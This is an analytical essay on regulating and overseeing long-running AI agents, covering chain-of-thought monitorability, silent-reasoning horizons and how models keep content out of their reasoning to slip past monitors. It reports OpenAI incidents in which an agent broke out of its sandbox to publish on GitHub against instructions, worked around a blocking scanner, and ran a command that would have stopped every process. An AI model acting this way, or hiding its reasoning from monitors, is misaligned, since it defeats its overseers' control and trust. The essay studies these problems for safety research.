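If far-sighted systems are dangerous and nobody can reliably make them safe, a government could prohibit them. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", strictly controlling the resources needed to build one, and making reporting mandatory so that governments can enforce the ban.

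In a Center for AI Policy interview with Cohen, the host relays the paper's definition, which covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen replies that some of these systems would be harmless or even very beneficial, but that nobody has a solid understanding of which ones or how to make them. Tests won't settle which ones are harmless, because a capable agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until deployment, and one can't safely give it a real opportunity to escape control. Years of successful tests on agents that don't recognise tests would provide little evidence about the first agent that does.

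The proposal doesn't depend on all of premise 1, since capable long-term planners could be dangerous even if some myopic systems are unsafe too. But people would have to accept losing useful systems, as Cohen's own alternative, Boxed Myopic AI, illustrates. In that setup, an agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only its reward in the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect that reward. Such an agent could give advice, but it couldn't run a business or maintain software over the internet.

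Cohen thinks systems that imitate people are much safer than strong reinforcement learners. In the interview, he describes language models as an awkward mixture because they are technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities come from imitation. That description fits less well now that developers use reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks. An agent that learned from the final results of long projects comes much closer to the definition than a chatbot does.

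The agent with notes is harder to classify. Nobody designed its network to pursue long-term goals, but the network and the notes together pursue them. A MONA agent is also hard to classify, since it may prefer a plan because the overseer expects that plan to work in the long term. A rule based on what an agent prefers might prohibit MONA, but a rule based on which later events can affect the credit an action receives would permit it.

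### Could a regulator recognise one?

Cohen suggests writing the definition into law and using proxies for how capable a system is. A regulator also has to establish that the system plans for the long term, which is harder than establishing its capability. Two other proposals offer possible measures. Osogami (2025), in *Position*, would regulate agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously rather than by the computing power used to train them. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes a proposal by Josh Joseph and Seán Boddy to measure an agent's "agency" from its internal representations, which could allow legal limits that vary with the risk of the application.

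| Candidate measure | What it picks up | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | How difficult a task the agent can complete | Frequent feedback can replace foresight |
| Length of autonomous action | How long the agent acts without a person | A simple reordering rule can run a vending machine for a year |
| Agency in hidden states | Internal signs of goal-directed behaviour | The long-term aim may be in the notes |
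| Choices between sooner and later rewards | Apparent patience | A patient agent with poor forecasts looks impatient |
| Delay between actions and training rewards | How late a result could reinforce an action | Someone can add a longer aim after training |

Farquhar and colleagues tried a more specific measure in the loan test. They compared the agent's own decisions with those of a frozen model that read the same summaries, reasoning that an agent which coordinates its two steps should gain more from making the second decision itself. The ordinary agent's advantage over the frozen model grew during training, which suggests that it was learning to coordinate. But the MONA agent had an advantage of about 50% without any hacking, because it had learned to make good decisions from neutral summaries. The measure therefore can't distinguish a coordinated scheme from ordinary skill.

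None of these measures can identify a long-term planning agent by itself. The delay between actions and training rewards comes closest to Cohen and colleagues' definition, and a regulator could establish it from a developer's training records without interpreting the network. The delay is one step for a MONA agent and a week for an agent whose reward comes at the end of a week-long project. A regulator could limit the delay for models above a certain capability, but would also have to inspect the instructions and memory that a company adds after training, since those are enough to give a model trained over short horizons an aim that lasts for years.

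## What the evidence means for overseeing long-running agents

An overseer can read an aim an agent keeps in its notes, and many safety researchers hope that the agent's plans are readable too. If a model can make a long plan only by writing it out, an overseer can read the plan and stop the agent before it gets far.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives two reasons to hope that an agent's written reasoning will reveal its plans. Current models tend to think in readable text, and on hard enough tasks they have to, because a single forward pass has too few layers for a long series of dependent steps. A change in training could remove the tendency. The second reason is stronger, but it applies only to planning that the model can't do silently.

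### When an overseer can count on seeing the plan

*S* is the longest planning task that a model can complete without writing, and *H* is the shortest planning task that would let it do serious harm, both measured by the time a person would need. An overseer can count on seeing some of the planning behind that harm only if *H* > *S*. If *H* were two hours, the margin would be 20 to 1 for a model with an *S* of 6 minutes and 3 to 1 for a model with an *S* of 40 minutes. Researchers have begun to measure *S*, but *H* is still a matter of opinion.

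*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires a developer to show only that the model can't do dangerous reasoning without writing it down. The model may still reason silently on harmless tasks, and its text doesn't have to be a faithful record of how it reached its answer.

A model also can't easily join many short stretches of silent thought into a long one, because a conclusion from the top layers of one forward pass can reach the bottom layers of the next only through a token the model writes. That token may be in the reasoning, a note or a command, so the model has to write some text to make a plan much longer than *S*.

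The text may not look like a plan, though. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, compares the agent to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary never mentions the revolution but still benefits from writing down train times. An agent could likewise do the incriminating part of its thinking silently and write out the rest. The relevant *H* is then smaller, because deciding to do something usually takes much less thought than working out how.

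### How much models can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

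In one test, AISI had models solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student 6 minutes at most.

That is a sharp break from the previous trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes and found the figure doubling every nine months. At that rate, models would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026, when OpenAI announced Astra, and 40 minutes around mid-2028. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different problems. AISI also first estimated 30 minutes for Astra and warned that some of the test problems might have been in the model's training data.

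*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, using 37 benchmarks, 31 of which required a single-token answer. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the 37, which left too few hard tasks to fit a reliable curve. A curve fitted to the short-answer results alone gave a 50% time horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Their best guess of 15 to 40 minutes depends heavily on these imaginary tasks, but the results for individual benchmarks don't.

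| Task, without written reasoning | Human time at which Astra succeeds half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |
| Sudoku | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
| Tower of London | 17 seconds | 14 to 23 seconds |

The tasks in the table closest to planning are the chess puzzles and the Tower of London, a psychological test of planning in which a person rearranges coloured balls on pegs in as few moves as possible. On both, Astra's silent horizon is a small fraction of its horizon in mathematics, so the 40-minute figure probably overstates how far Astra can plan in silence. But no puzzle closely resembles planning against an overseer, so the shorter figures don't rule out such planning.

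In the discussion under the estimate, one reader argued that even 4 minutes is long enough for a person to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking first steps. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for real long-term planning if AI companies are moderately competent, but called the trend extremely concerning. Measuring *S* better wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about *H*.

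*S* also depends on the setting. When the researchers added the numbers 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers carried no information, but they gave the model more token positions to compute in before it answered. An agent in the middle of a long task often has plenty of text after a problem first appears, so tests on short prompts may underestimate what it can work out silently.

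### Why the margin is shrinking

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better before any further training also reasoned better silently, and some changes in architecture helped too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

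Architecture matters because the necessity argument depends on a fixed number of layers. A design called recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before the model writes a token, much as the Sokoban network does before each move. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes this has a minimal effect on monitorability. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to greater capability. The essay disputes that capability fully explains the decline, which was larger than past trends would predict. If OpenAI is right, the problem will be harder to fix, because a developer can drop recurrent depth more easily than it can give up capability.

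To measure how well a model controls its reasoning, researchers ask it to solve a problem while keeping something out of that reasoning, such as the word "chromosome" in a question about genetics. Lee, He and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final outputs. In OpenAI's tests on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Lee and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning reduced control, while Wang, Low and colleagues report that it increased control, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training.

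Long reasoning still offers some protection. AISI found that recent models have difficulty keeping something out of their reasoning once the text runs to tens of thousands of words. The models in these tests were explicitly told to do so, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI also gave Astra mathematical side tasks to solve without a monitor noticing. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. This supports the necessity argument for tasks that are too hard to do silently, although the monitor knew to look for an irrelevant mathematics problem, and a real overseer wouldn't know what to look for. AISI also found that recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did.

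*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into five conditions in sequence, any of which can fail, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem, the earliest failed condition is where monitoring first failed. Locating the failure this way would be more informative than a single score, because a model that reasons without writing it down and a monitor that misses what the model has written need different fixes.

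### Foresight on the page that does no work

An overseer can also misjudge a plan that is fully written out. In the four-in-a-row experiments, models usually kept their move after researchers deleted the deeper lines of play from their reasoning. An agent might likewise write a careful ten-step plan that has little effect on what it does next.

A monitor that flags every written scheme can raise false alarms. Suppose one run in a thousand involves a real scheme, and in 1% of the harmless runs the agent writes down a scheme that it then ignores. For every real scheme it catches, the monitor will raise about ten false alarms, and reviewers may stop taking the alarms seriously.

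False reassurance is probably worse. An agent might write that deleting a file could break a later step and that it should check first, then delete it without checking. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning would conclude that the agent had considered the consequences. Similarly, in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026), Brodsky reports on research suggesting that monitors may miss misbehaviour when little except the reasoning would reveal it.

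Common measures of reasoning quality don't detect this problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer). A model could score perfectly on both and still write pages of lookahead that have no effect on its choice, because coverage only checks whether needed reasoning is missing. The paper leaves it to separate tests to check whether the text matches the model's actual reasoning and its final output.

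Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and an overseer who only counts mentions can't tell which. Korbak and colleagues warn that training on the reasoning might make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions, but add that it could also teach the model to reason in safer ways.

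The same pressure can arise even if developers never reward or penalise the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model to give final answers that look good may also change its reasoning, because the same weights often produce both. Developers may also use a model's reasoning to find and fix exploits in their training environments. Over several training runs, this could favour exploits that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

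Asking a model to be more open isn't enough either. When OpenAI prompted Astra to make its reasoning easier to monitor, monitors did no better at catching its hacks. A better way to check whether written foresight affects a decision is to delete passages of the reasoning and run the decision again, as in the four-in-a-row experiments. Each check requires an extra run, so an overseer would have to save it for the few decisions with the most at stake.

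### An hour of trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to some of its staff. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

In one evaluation, an agent had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat program, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which ask for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, blocked access to outside sites, so it spent an hour finding a weakness that let it publish. In another case, the same agent tried to obtain other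 systems' private solutions and worked around a scanner that had blocked it. It wrote openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

Neither incident required a long plan. If an agent thinks only about its next attempt, and each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a gap, it has an 18% chance of finding one within 10 attempts and an 87% chance within 100. OpenAI doesn't report how far ahead the model planned, but persistence alone could explain the hour. If so, an overseer who searched the model's reasoning for a long-term scheme would have found only plans for the next attempt.

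OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and the company warns that evaluations for shorter-horizon models may miss it too. A half-hour test can't show what a model does when it has an hour. Developers also had little reason to look for this behaviour in older models, because those models gave up. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A short test would miss that because the instructions are still recent when it ends.

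OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It built a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far in a run and can pause the session and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

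This evidence is encouraging but limited. The replays covered situations that OpenAI already knew about, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

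### What to check, and when it helps

OpenAI's incidents show why approving each action separately isn't enough. But the best alternative depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

| What the overseer checks | If the agent looks a step or two ahead | If the agent plans far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | Often enough for one harmful act, but misses harm that builds up over many attempts | Weak, because every step of a plan can look harmless |
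| Whole trajectories | Most informative, because the pattern is visible even if nobody planned it | Useful but late, because the agent has already carried out part of the plan |
| Written plans | Good for the reason behind the next action, misleading about anything later | Earliest warning, if the agent has to write the plan and then acts on it |
| Internal representations | May reveal a leaning towards the next action | Could reveal a silent plan, but still unproven for plans of several actions |

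A monitor can catch much more sabotage when it sees an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Two of the benchmarks in Astra's silent-reasoning tests had the model act as a monitor for sabotage. With a threshold that flagged 1.5% of harmless cases, it detected 54% of the sabotage when it saw only actions and 99% when it also saw reasoning. This advantage would shrink for agents that reveal less in their text. An overseer needs both, since a monitor that reads only reasoning has no evidence when an agent acts without writing. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads both.

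A short-sighted agent's written reasoning is still useful for judging its current step. The model that worked around the scanner wrote down why it was taking its current step, and a reviewer could have acted on that without knowing whether the model had any further plan. Overseers should give less weight to what such an agent writes about much later steps. They should also review the agent's notes separately, because the notes may contain a long-term aim.

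A trajectory monitor can respond to an agent's actions without determining whether the agent planned them. For example, it can pause an agent that has tried six different routes to a site it isn't allowed to visit, even if the agent is only retrying out of habit. But if the agent is far-sighted, the monitor may detect nothing unusual until late, because the early steps of a good plan can look like ordinary work.

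Monitoring a model's internal representations would matter most if agents planned far ahead without writing their plans down. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read these representations, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on reading reasoning is "progressively diminishing". The probes that predicted an agent's tool calls before it wrote any reasoning suggest that such monitors can detect a single upcoming choice. To detect an unwritten plan, they would have to find an aim that might not affect any action for hundreds of steps, and researchers have no known examples to train them on.

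Pausing an agent before an action it can't undo helps however far ahead the agent plans. Developers have to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible, and they can easily overlook publishing because a post can usually be deleted. OpenAI quickly closed its model's public submission on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.
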